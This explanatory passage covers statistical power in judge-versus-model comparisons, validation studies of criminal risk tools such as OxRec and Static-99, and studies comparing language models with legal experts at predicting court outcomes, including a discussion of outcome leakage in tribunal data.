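Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 test cases right. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 8 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases, so 400 cases give plus or minus 4 points and 1,600 give plus or minus 2.

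A comparison is more precise if both parties decide the same cases. As in the comparison of the PSA with the Dane County judges, only the cases that one party gets right and the other gets wrong matter. McNemar's test, the standard method, uses only those cases. When a judge decides after seeing a model's recommendation, they are the cases in which she overrides it.

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. For a power of 80 percent and the usual 5 percent significance level, it can be written as

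*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *G*²) / *G*²

where *D* is the share of cases that only one party gets right and *G* is the true difference in accuracy. If a judge with a model is 3 points more accurate than the model alone and overrides it in 15 percent of cases, the formula gives about 1,300 cases. She would be expected to override the model in 195 of them and to be right in 117 and wrong in 78. The table gives the number of cases needed for other gains and override rates.

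| True gain | 10% overrides | 15% overrides | 30% overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |

In the invented Court B, the judge overrode the model in 100 of 1,000 cases and was right in 60 of them, so she made 20 fewer mistakes than the model. If her overrides were no better than coin flips, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The court would need nearly 2,000 cases to reliably detect a true gain of 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000.

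Small tests can also exaggerate gains. If the judge with the 3-point gain were tested on 100 cases and overrode the model in 15, she would have to be right in at least 12 of those 15 for a significant result, which has about a 9 percent chance of happening. A significant result would therefore show a gain of at least 9 points, at least three times her true gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers often used tests that were too small. One language test with 147 questions could reliably detect only improvements of more than about 5 points, but papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points on it.

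Complementarity is especially hard to establish because it also requires a comparison with the human alone. A judge can't easily decide the same case twice, once with the model and once without it, because she may remember it. If researchers use separate sets of cases, detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 83 percent takes about 2,600 cases in each set. Kotawala found that paired comparisons of language models, which test both models on the same questions, typically needed less than half as many questions as the formula for separate samples gives.

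These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If ten judges decide 1,000 cases, or if many of the cases depend on the same point of law, the test contains less information than its size suggests. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions. The test was too small to separate four of the nine pairs reliably, and that number rose to six when he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

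A legal test set with a few hundred cases will often fail to show complementarity even where it exists, unless the gain is large. A non-significant difference in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the human adds nothing. A larger test set would help, but not if the inputs reveal the answer, a problem known as *leakage*.

### Finding out which errors to expect

Overall accuracy does not show a judge which types of case the model tends to get wrong. If a test has 100 cases split equally among five types, each type has only 20. A model that gets 4 of those 20 wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent on that type. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of language models in twelve languages, does not rank models within a language because it has only about 26 questions for each. With so few questions, two models that disagreed on a quarter of them would have to differ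 by 34 points to be ranked reliably at a stricter significance level of 1 percent.

Suppose the model is wrong in 60 percent of cases of one type. Routinely overriding it in those cases would then do more good than harm, if both kinds of mistake count equally. Showing reliably that the true figure is above 50 percent would take about 190 cases of that type. If the type makes up 5 percent of all cases, a randomly chosen test set would need about 3,900 cases.

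A court can reduce the work by checking only the cases where the judge and the model disagreed. In the 1,300-case comparison above, they agreed on 1,105 cases, so experts would need to determine the right answer only in the 195 overrides to find out which was more often right. This works for legal questions that a panel can answer from the file, though not for bail, and it would not show how accurate the judge or the model was overall.

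## Validation studies of criminal risk tools in new places and groups

A court that borrows a tool built on other people's cases can test it before relying on it. A *validation study* applies an existing tool to people whose cases played no part in building it. For a tool that predicts reoffending within two years, researchers take four steps:

1. Choose people who left court or prison at least two years ago.
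2. Find the score each of them received at the time, or work it out from the file.
3. Search police or court records for new arrests or convictions.
4. Compare the scores with those outcomes.

Comparing a tool's predictions with observed reoffending gives an AUC, which measures ranking, and can also show calibration. The ratio of expected to observed reoffenders is a simple check on calibration. If a tool's probabilities add up to 200 reoffenders and only 100 people reoffend, the ratio is 2, and the estimates are on average twice as high as they should be. The study has to leave out people who stayed in custody (the selective labels problem).

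### Two reviews and their adjectives

The range of 0.64 to 0.73 quoted earlier for six pretrial tools comes from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021). They found only 11 studies by December 2018 and call the tools' performance typically "good to excellent".

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of nearly 600,000 people in seven countries. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. In the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. The table shows the averages for tools with at least two such studies.

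| Tool | Studies | Average AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCRA (US federal probation) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Static-99 (sexual offending) | 4 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.73 |
| LSI-R (general reoffending) | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |
| PCL-R (psychopathy checklist) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |

Fazel and colleagues call the evidence for these tools "poor to moderate". Their numbers overlap with those of the pretrial review, so the two teams disagree mainly about what counts as good. Fazel and colleagues looked for studies of 11 tools and found no qualifying studies for two of them, and only studies published by the developers for another two.

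### How much of the spread is chance

If a tool's true AUC is 0.66, 95 percent of study results would fall within the ranges shown in the table. These ranges come from a standard approximation that Fazel and colleagues also used for studies that gave no confidence interval.

| People followed | Reoffenders | Likely range of the measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.47–0.85 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.52–0.80 |
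| 500 | 25 | 0.54–0.78 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.60–0.72 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.64–0.68 |

With ten reoffenders, chance could produce almost any value between 0.42 and 0.82. The number of reoffenders matters more than the total number of people studied, so guidelines recommend that a validation study include at least 100 cases of the outcome being predicted.

Chance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because small studies typically reported higher AUCs than large ones, and chance would lower their AUCs as often as raise them. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, although a statistical test found no clear sign of this. Studies with a tool's developer among the authors also tended to report higher AUCs. The LSI-R's AUC still ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 across six independent studies of 696 to 22,533 people, so real differences between places remain.

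Large studies have weaknesses too. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 as having a high risk of bias, though they used a checklist designed for medicine, which may be too strict for crime research. In ten of them, the outcome data covered only one state or region, so a man who moved from Ohio to Texas and robbed someone there would be counted as not having reoffended.

### Calibration and rare events

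Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a points table for men convicted of sexual offenses. In one, which followed 17,455 men in the United States, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the records showed (interval 1.75 to 2.07). In the other, which followed 475 men in California, the ratio was 1.3 (interval 0.87 to 1.96), so the tool may have been well calibrated there or may have predicted nearly twice the true risk. About 23 new arrests would produce an interval that wide.

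Recorded sexual reoffending is rare, and recorded terrorist reoffending is rarer still. Several countries assess people convicted of violent extremism with a guide called VERA-2R, in which the assessor rates a list of indicators and then makes an overall judgment. If a country released 300 such prisoners and nine committed another terrorist offense, a study of all 300 would measure the AUC only to within about 0.20 either way. Moving one of the nine from "high risk" to "low risk" would lower the share of reoffenders correctly flagged by 11 percentage points. At that rate, reaching the recommended 100 outcomes would take more than 3,300 releases. Researchers could get more cases by pooling several countries or counting any violent offense, but then they would be testing the tool on different people or a different outcome.

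Some critics conclude that nobody can predict rare violence. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais and co-authors reply that pretrial tools predict new violent crime much better than chance. Both sides have a point, because a tool can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose the country flags 60 of its 300 prisoners, including five of the nine who would reoffend. That is far better than chance, yet the other 55 would not have reoffended.

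### Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Sometimes the data lack cases from one particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. The prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, including Static-99 and the PCL-R. It considered some of the results when deciding his security level, temporary absences and whether to recommend parole. Ewert objected that the developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

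The trial record described in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) contained little evidence on whether the risk tools worked differently for Indigenous people. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought it more likely than not that they did, but could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. A 2013 study suggested that the PCL-R predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on it.

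The outcome depended on who had to supply the missing evidence. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools probably gave false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate, and the majority held that using the tools for years without checking them broke that duty. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores.

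Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The ruling therefore does not establish that the tools were inaccurate.

The majority also found that research would have been feasible. A 2015 study listed by Fazel and colleagues supports this, since it followed 1,692 Aboriginal and 24,758 other Canadian offenders for five years. However, the study tested a different tool, the LS/CMI, and one of that tool's developers led the study.

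### Women

Women are a minority in most criminal justice data, and a tool that ignores sex can overstate their risk. Suppose 40 percent of men with a certain score reoffend, but only 25 percent of women with that score do. If 80 percent of the people in the training data are men, the tool will estimate a 37 percent risk for everyone with that score, which is slightly too low for men and much too high for women.

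Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2016 paper by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues as evidence that risk tools that treat women like men may overpredict women's reoffending. Fazel and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that the PCRA, the tool with the highest average AUC in their review, is poorly calibrated for women.

Desmarais and colleagues found only small and mixed differences in predictive validity between men and women. This is consistent with Skeem's result if they measured validity by AUC. In the example above, the tool could rank women by risk as well as it ranks men while overstating every woman's risk. Checking calibration separately for each sex would reveal the error, and a separate table for converting women's scores into probabilities would correct it. But such a table can be unreliable when the sample is small, and one Australian study of the LS/CMI had only 113 women, compared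 with 569 men.

### OxRec in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service advises courts and prosecutors on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 its staff have used OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. They applied it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

The country's justice inspectorate examined the tool between January and October 2025. Its report, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), came out on 12 February 2026, according to Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*

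OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service also uses it for people who never went to prison and for suspects who have not been convicted. When the developers tested it on Dutch data before its introduction, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and its estimates were too high. They lowered everyone's estimate in the same way but kept the Swedish weights. Seena Fazel, who led OxRec's development, was also first author of the sentencing review, which found that developers' studies tend to report higher AUCs, so the Dutch figure of 0.68 may itself be too high.

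The inspectorate also found that the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the original. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch definition includes volunteering and looking after children.

The service left out two of the original inputs without re-estimating the other weights. To avoid discrimination, it did not ask about migration background. Instead, the formula gives everyone 30.75 percent of that factor's weight, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis get estimates that are too low.

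The software added three errors of its own:

- It swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the right formula by accident.
- It used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of 0.571, which made those people's estimates too low.

The inspectorate ran the formula on every possible combination of inputs, with and without the software errors and missing inputs, and compared the resulting risk categories.

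| OxRec's category as used | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These percentages describe simulated combinations of inputs, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower. "Intended" means what the developers' formula would have given, which is not necessarily a more accurate prediction of what people went on to do.

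Probation officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, but their final judgment matched its category in 78 percent of cases. They had heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss. They also could not see how much each factor had contributed to an estimate. Child protection workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a fault had produced a wrong score, but OxRec's errors went undetected for years. Those errors averaged about 5 or 6 percentage points for general reoffending, which is hard to notice in a single case.

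The probation service has paused OxRec, as ANP reported in *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) told parliament in a letter that the aim is to bring it back once all the improvements are in place, and promised an update in autumn 2026.

Two of the remaining inputs, income and neighborhood, may be harder to deal with. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the probation service is investigating possibly discriminatory elements. Retraining the formula on Dutch data could make this problem worse, because income and neighborhood might receive larger weights when migration background is left out.

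### Rearrest as a record of crime

Validation studies compare scores with recorded events, and records of crime are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighborhoods, and 200 in each commit a drug offense within a year. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and catch half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the second. The records then show 100 reoffenders in the first neighborhood and 50 in the second. A tool that gives the two groups risks of 10 and 5 percent is perfectly calibrated to arrests, although both groups reoffend equally often. Because most tools count past arrests or convictions, the extra arrests in the first neighborhood would also raise the scores of the people arrested when they are next assessed.

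Arrest data are probably more distorted for offenses that police find by stopping and searching people than for those that victims report. Using convictions instead of arrests removes some mistaken arrests, but convictions depend on prosecutors' choices and plea deals. Missed court dates depend less on policing because the court records them.

Supervision can also distort the record. One study that Fazel and colleagues reviewed counted people whom a court had sent back for breaking probation rules. Someone who reports to an officer every week has more chances to be caught than someone who reports once a month.

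Desmarais and colleagues distinguish three questions that people often conflate in debates about race: whether Black and Brown people get higher scores, whether they offend more or only appear to because of unfair policing, and whether the tools overstate their risk relative to their actual rates of offending. The researchers consider the third question the one relevant to predictive validity. But researchers with only arrest data cannot answer it without assuming an answer to the second.

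### The case for the tools

Defenders of these tools point out that several work about equally well across racial groups. Desmarais and colleagues found generally similar predictive validity across groups where they could check, but it was notably lower for defendants of color in three comparisons.

Equal performance on one measure can hide a difference on another. Suppose that, among both Black and white defendants, 20 percent of the people a tool labels low-risk reoffend, as do 60 percent of those it labels high-risk. The tool is then calibrated for both groups.

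| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Here the AUC is even slightly higher for Black defendants, but those who would not have reoffended are three times as likely to be rated high risk. In a well-known 2016 dispute over this kind of difference, the news organization ProPublica criticized COMPAS for its unequal false positive rates, and the tool's maker replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can fully meet both standards.

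The defenders' other main argument is that the alternative to the tools is human judges, whose accuracy has rarely been tested. Fazel and colleagues criticize the evidence for the tools but accept that the tools are typically more accurate than unstructured human judgment. In the study of 62 bail judges, one of the few to test judges' accuracy, most judges did worse than a simple points table.

This is a good reason to hold judges and tools to the same standard, but it does not justify using a tool on a group it has not been tested on. Judges' mistakes vary between judges, and an appeal can correct some of them, but a wrong weight in a national formula skews results in the same direction for everyone it applies to until someone checks the code.

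### What local revalidation can repair

The easiest fault to repair is an overall level of risk that is too high or too low. Researchers can correct it by multiplying everyone's estimated odds of reoffending by the same number. If a tool estimates a 20 percent risk for people of whom 10 percent reoffend, multiplying the odds by 0.44 corrects that estimate and lowers an estimate of 50 percent to 31 percent. This takes fairly few cases because researchers have to estimate only one number. But the ranking and the AUC stay the same, and a group whose risk was overstated compared with others stays overstated compared with them. The adjustment of OxRec had the same limits.

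Repairing the ranking means changing the inputs or their weights, which takes more data. Virginia has done this with its pretrial tool, according to *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023). The state updated the tool after a 2009 study found that some of the inputs did not predict outcomes, and revised it again in 2016 because some risk categories did not differ significantly in their outcomes. A 2022 study rated both versions good to excellent, but the earlier one did slightly better, so revising a tool does not always improve it. Colorado revised its tool in 2020, and a follow-up study found that its predictions had improved from fair to good.

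The Dutch probation service could have done the same. It had enough cases, first from the original Dutch test and later from years of its own records.

Revalidation can also show that a risk label is misleading. The Dutch service uses a version of Static-99 that rates a man "high risk" if his chance of reoffending is at least 19.6 percent, while OxRec's "high" category for general reoffending starts at 50 percent. Staff see only the Static-99 category, not the probability. The one Dutch validation of Static-99 used data from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but it did not check calibration, so nobody knows whether 19.6 percent is accurate for Dutch offenders.

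Researchers who recalculate risk scores from a tool's published formula test only the formula and will miss mistakes like OxRec's swapped equations. To find such mistakes, they have to use the scores that staff saw.

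## Models against legal experts in predicting court outcomes

A lawyer who advises a client to sue or settle is predicting what a court will decide. Researchers can check such predictions against published judgments, without tracking people over time. Models have beaten legal experts in some contests and lost in others, even though the experts know the rules and make these predictions for a living. The result depends heavily on which cases and documents the researchers could get.

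### How disputes drop out of the record

Most legal disputes end without a judgment, and those that reach one are not typical. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a dismissed worker claims £20,000 and each side would spend £4,000 on a hearing. If both think she has a 50 percent chance of winning, she expects to gain £6,000 from a hearing after costs, and the employer expects to lose £14,000. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. Settlement is impossible only if she rates her chances more than 40 percentage points higher than the employer does (their joint costs of £8,000 divided by the £20,000 claim).

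Two sides rarely disagree much about a clear case, so clear cases tend to settle and close ones tend to go to court. Priest and Klein concluded that claimants should win roughly half of the cases that reach judgment, whatever share of all disputes has merit. Their conclusion assumes that both sides have equal stakes and equally good information. An employer that fears a precedent, for example, will pay extra to settle the cases it might lose, so claimants will win a smaller share of the rest.

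A model trained on judgments learns mostly from close cases, so its test score is a poor guide to how well it would predict the ordinary disputes that lawyers advise on. This is another form of the selective labels problem, because nobody knows how a court would have decided the disputes that settled.

Other cases are decided but never appear in a database. Many trial rulings have no written opinion, and courts seal files that contain trade secrets or details about children. US federal courts put most other filings online but charge 10 cents a page, up to $3 per document, so three long documents from each of 10,000 cases could cost $90,000. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied French child custody rulings using a university subscription to a database of appeal decisions. He could not guarantee that the database was complete, and found that some judges' decisions were missing.

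The most useful documents for forecasting are often the hardest to get. In the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, a case starts with the worker's claim form and the employer's response. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), researchers can seldom see either document. They usually have to work from the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding who won.

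Researchers then remove more cases themselves. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) started with more than 50,000 tribunal decisions from January 2011 to August 2023.

| Stage | Decisions left |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 52,339 |
| Without one-page decisions | 19,090 |
| With enough information on facts and claims | 14,582 |

Many of the one-page decisions record that the worker withdrew the claim or that the employer never responded. Removing them makes sense because they contain almost no facts, but it also removes some of the outcomes that are easiest to predict. In the remaining test cases, claimants won fully or partly 54 percent of the time. That is close to Priest and Klein's prediction, though including the short decisions might change the figure.

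The European Court of Human Rights filters its cases even more. In 2020 it processed about 41,700 applications and dismissed 37,289 as inadmissible, and only 1,901 led to judgments, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues.

The remaining cases cover many kinds of dispute and many years. The tribunal has 54 codes for types of claim. If the 14,582 cases were spread evenly over those codes and 13 years, there would be about 21 per code per year. A case can have several codes, so common claims have more cases than this, but rare ones have fewer. Zambrano's 18,937 custody rulings come from 36 appeal courts, with 1,620 from Paris and only 12 from Cayenne in French Guiana.

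Splitting the data further can still improve predictions if the smaller set is closer to the new cases. Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and a general model on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge models reached F-scores of up to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times more training data. He takes this as evidence that individual judges have stable habits. But part of the gap may have a simpler cause. French courts placed the child with the mother in 67 percent of these rulings, and a judge who does so almost every time is easy to predict from few cases.

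### Contests over the US Supreme Court

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), by Theodore Ruger and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of a model with legal experts. For the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2002, 83 experts, mostly law professors, predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling in cases within their specialty. The model predicted the same outcomes from six facts about each case, such as the type of issue, the court the case came from and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative.

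The model was right in 75 percent of cases and the experts in 59 percent, as Legal Futures' *The robot judge* also reports. The model consisted of one decision tree for each justice. The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, for example, predicted that she would vote to reverse the lower court's ruling if it was liberal.

The model learned from only 628 past cases, so a small dataset does not always favor humans. But that is more than 100 cases for each of its six inputs, well above the 15 to 20 that Dawes thought a regression might need. The same nine justices had decided all of those cases, so the model did not have to predict decisions by new judges.

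The experts correctly predicted about 68 percent of individual justices' votes, compared with 67 percent for the model. They predicted case outcomes less accurately than the model, largely because they did worse on the moderate justices, whose votes decided close cases. The much simpler rule of always predicting "reverse" would probably have beaten the experts' 59 percent accuracy, because the Court usually reverses around two-thirds of the rulings it reviews. With only 68 cases, the model's 75 percent accuracy on outcomes has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

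Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman later tested a model on almost two centuries of Supreme Court decisions in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017). Using only information available before each decision, the model predicted 70 percent of outcomes correctly. This is lower than the earlier 75 percent, but the test was harder because the Court's members and the law changed over that period.

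In *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (2017), the same three researchers used over 600,000 predictions by more than 7,000 people in an open online tournament. They compared more than 275,000 ways of combining the predictions. The best was right in 80.8 percent of cases, but with so many compared, that score may be partly luck. The crowd, the model and the 2002 experts also predicted different sets of cases, so these percentages do not show which of them is best. But they suggest that many people's combined forecasts can be much more useful than a single expert's, as with Zöller and colleagues' groups of physicians.

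### Two experts and four models on employment claims

Xie and colleagues' study of the Employment Tribunal is a more recent and much larger comparison. They used GPT-4-turbo to extract the facts and claims from each judgment, and told it to put the outcome in separate fields. A legal expert then read the full judgments of the 1,371 test cases and recorded who had won.

The human forecasters were two law PhD candidates who specialize in UK employment law. For each case they read a summary of the facts, averaging 88 words, and a list of the claims, averaging 34. They predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or partly win, or whether the case would end some other way, such as a procedural order. They worked separately and could consult textbooks but not look up the case. Their agreement with each other was only moderate.

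The models received the same summaries. BERT and T5, two fairly small language models from before ChatGPT, were first trained on 11,838 other tribunal cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such training, but some versions received two or five example cases. The table shows the best version of each model.

| Who predicted | Accuracy | Weighted F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, average | 69.3% | 0.672 |
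| T5 | 62.4% | 0.564 |
| GPT-4 | 54.0% | 0.551 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 0.550 |
| BERT | 44.6% | 0.427 |

Sargeant and Steffek report in *Benchmarking Case Outcome Prediction for the UK Employment Tribunal* that the experts' F-score was about 19 percent higher than T5's. The absolute difference is 0.108. The experts' lead in accuracy is about 7 percentage points, or 95 cases. Always predicting that the claimant loses would have been right 45 percent of the time, slightly more often than BERT.

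The experts' lead over T5 was larger on the simpler task of predicting whether the claimant would win at least part of the claim. The experts were right 81 percent of the time and T5 was right 72 percent of the time.

Both the models and the experts predicted partial wins poorly. T5 identified only about 20 of the 305, because it hardly ever predicted one. GPT-4 identified about 165 and the experts about 92, but GPT-4 predicted a partial win in around 460 cases, and most of those predictions were wrong. Its F-score for partial wins was 0.431, compared with 0.391 for the experts. In the conference talk *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, Steffek (2026) counts the partial-win results as evidence that AI does better than humans on complex cases. He also cites the "other" outcomes, but the test set had only 11 of these, of which GPT-4 identified four and the experts none.

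### Passing the hard cases to the model

The experts also marked the cases in which they were less than 50 percent confident of their prediction. On these cases, their accuracy fell to 47.7 percent and their F-score to 0.448, while T5 had an accuracy of 53.5 percent and an F-score of 0.480. A law firm could therefore consider a deferral rule in which lawyers predict most outcomes themselves and use the model's prediction when they find a case hard.

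The gain depends on *h*, the share of cases that the experts marked as hard, which the paper does not give:

accuracy of the pair = 0.693 + *h* × (0.535 − 0.477)

If *h* is 20 percent, there are about 274 hard cases. The experts would predict about 131 of them correctly and T5 about 147, so giving these cases to T5 would add 16 correct predictions. Accuracy over all 1,371 cases would rise from the experts' 69.3 percent to 70.5 percent. This would be complementarity, because T5 alone reached only 62.4 percent. The gain would be 0.6 points if *h* is 10 percent and 2.3 points if it is 40 percent. It cannot be more than about 3.4 points, because *h* can be at most 59 percent. If *h* were higher, the experts could not have reached 69.3 percent overall, even by predicting all the other cases correctly.

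This calculation uses the test results to choose the rule, so it probably overstates how well the rule would do on new cases. Of the four models, only T5 was more accurate than the experts on the hard cases, and nobody would have known beforehand to choose it for those cases. With around 274 hard cases, a difference of 16 could also be due to chance. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to fix it in advance and apply it to new cases.

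T5's advantage might come from guessing the most common outcome when a summary contains too little information, rather than from understanding the hard cases better. That is the best guess in such cases, and T5 had learned from thousands of cases which outcome was most common. It predicted that the claimant would lose in about 59 percent of all test cases, although claimants lost only 45 percent of them. If guessing this way explains T5's advantage, telling the experts how often claimants lose might help them as much as the model would.

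### A reversed result in 2026

In July 2026, Watson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, reported the opposite result. They predicted the outcome of each claim instead of the whole case. A worker may win a claim for unpaid wages and lose one for discrimination in the same judgment. Their data contain 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The language model DeepSeek extracted the claims and labeled the outcomes of 32,030 for training, and a human expert labeled the other 1,128 for testing.

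The human forecasters were again law PhD students who specialize in employment law. They saw the fact summaries from the 2024 dataset and a short description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age". They predicted a win, a loss or another outcome, with a suggested time of about a minute and a half per claim. The scores below are macro F-scores, which weight the three outcomes equally.

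| Who predicted | Macro F-score |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek with five examples | 0.54 |
| Legal experts | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek without examples | 0.47 |

The paper states that every model outperformed the experts, but DeepSeek without examples did not. The best model was one of the simplest. It learns a weight for each three-word phrase from the training claims, which are its only source of information about employment law, and then adds up the weights of the phrases that appear in the text.

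### Phrases that give the answer away

A judge who has decided against a worker may write that "the claimant failed to" prove something. If a summary of the judgment repeats those words, a model can learn to associate them with losing. This is leakage, because nobody could have written that phrase before the hearing. The model's score then measures how well it recognizes a decision already made rather than how well it would forecast a new one.

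Leakage can be harder to spot. One summary that Xie and colleagues print concerns a business adviser who claimed a redundancy payment and won. It gives his age as 70, his service as "8 complete years" and his pay as £496 a week. A tribunal needs these figures to work out the payment, and a judge has less reason to set them out if the claim fails.

Watson and colleagues tested for leakage in several ways. The experts marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims as having text that revealed the outcome. All but one of the trained models did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not pick up a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed".

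They then used DeepSeek to identify which of the 5,000 phrases the best model used might reveal the outcome, and it picked 200. Removing these phrases at different stages gave the following results.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro F-score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| All in training, but not the 200 in the test | 0.609 |
| All except the 200, in both training and test | 0.616 |
| Only the 200 | 0.561 |

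A model using only the 200 phrases scored higher than the experts. But a model without access to them did almost as well as the original model, so it must have used other predictive patterns. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use judgments to study prediction if they check for leakage first.

Both halves of this result depend on whether DeepSeek chose the right phrases, and the evidence that it did is weak. A law professor and a PhD candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. Those answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67 percent of the phrases and the professor's on 53 percent. One of the 200 phrases is "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a worker would use it in her claim form. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a fair basis for a forecast,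 and the score of 0.561 overstates the effect of leakage.

The opposite mistake, missing a giveaway, matters more for the comparison with experts because the retrained model could still use anything DeepSeek missed. A judge's account of the facts may also favor the winner through emphasis and selection, even without a telltale phrase. The score of 0.616 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well the model would predict the outcomes of claims before a hearing.

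A further problem is that language models may have been trained on the published judgments, or on articles about them. This does not seem to have helped much here, since GPT-4 and DeepSeek did worse than models trained only on the tribunal data and, in some cases, general text.

### Why the two tribunal studies are hard to compare

The experts' F-score was 0.672 in 2024 and about 0.51 in 2026, but this does not mean that experts did worse. The earlier figure is a weighted average, in which the 11 "other" cases hardly count. In a macro average, they count as much as the 618 losses. Averaging Xie and colleagues' published scores for the four outcomes equally gives these results:

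| Who predicted in 2024 | Weighted F-score | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 0.672 | 0.475 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.550 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4 | 0.551 | 0.439 |
| T5 | 0.564 | 0.375 |

The experts still come first, but by much less, and T5 drops from second place to last of these four. The studies also use different units and categories. The 2026 study has no category for partial wins and counts a claim as lost if the worker withdrew it or the parties settled.

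That last choice puts lawyers at a disadvantage, because an employer with a weak defense has good reason to settle, so a strong claim may be labeled "loss". The experts knew about this rule but had no way to learn how often it applied, whereas the models had 32,030 labeled claims to learn from. About 12 percent of claims in the data are labeled "other", mostly because of procedural events that may not be predictable from the facts of a dispute. If the experts scored 0.72 on wins and on losses but only 0.10 on "other", their macro average would be 0.51.

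Working from summaries put the experts at a disadvantage in both studies. As in other experiments with vignettes, the experts lacked the private information that a lawyer would get from a real client's documents and witnesses. Xie and colleagues note that a summary may also omit the fact that decided the case, such as a claim form arriving too late.

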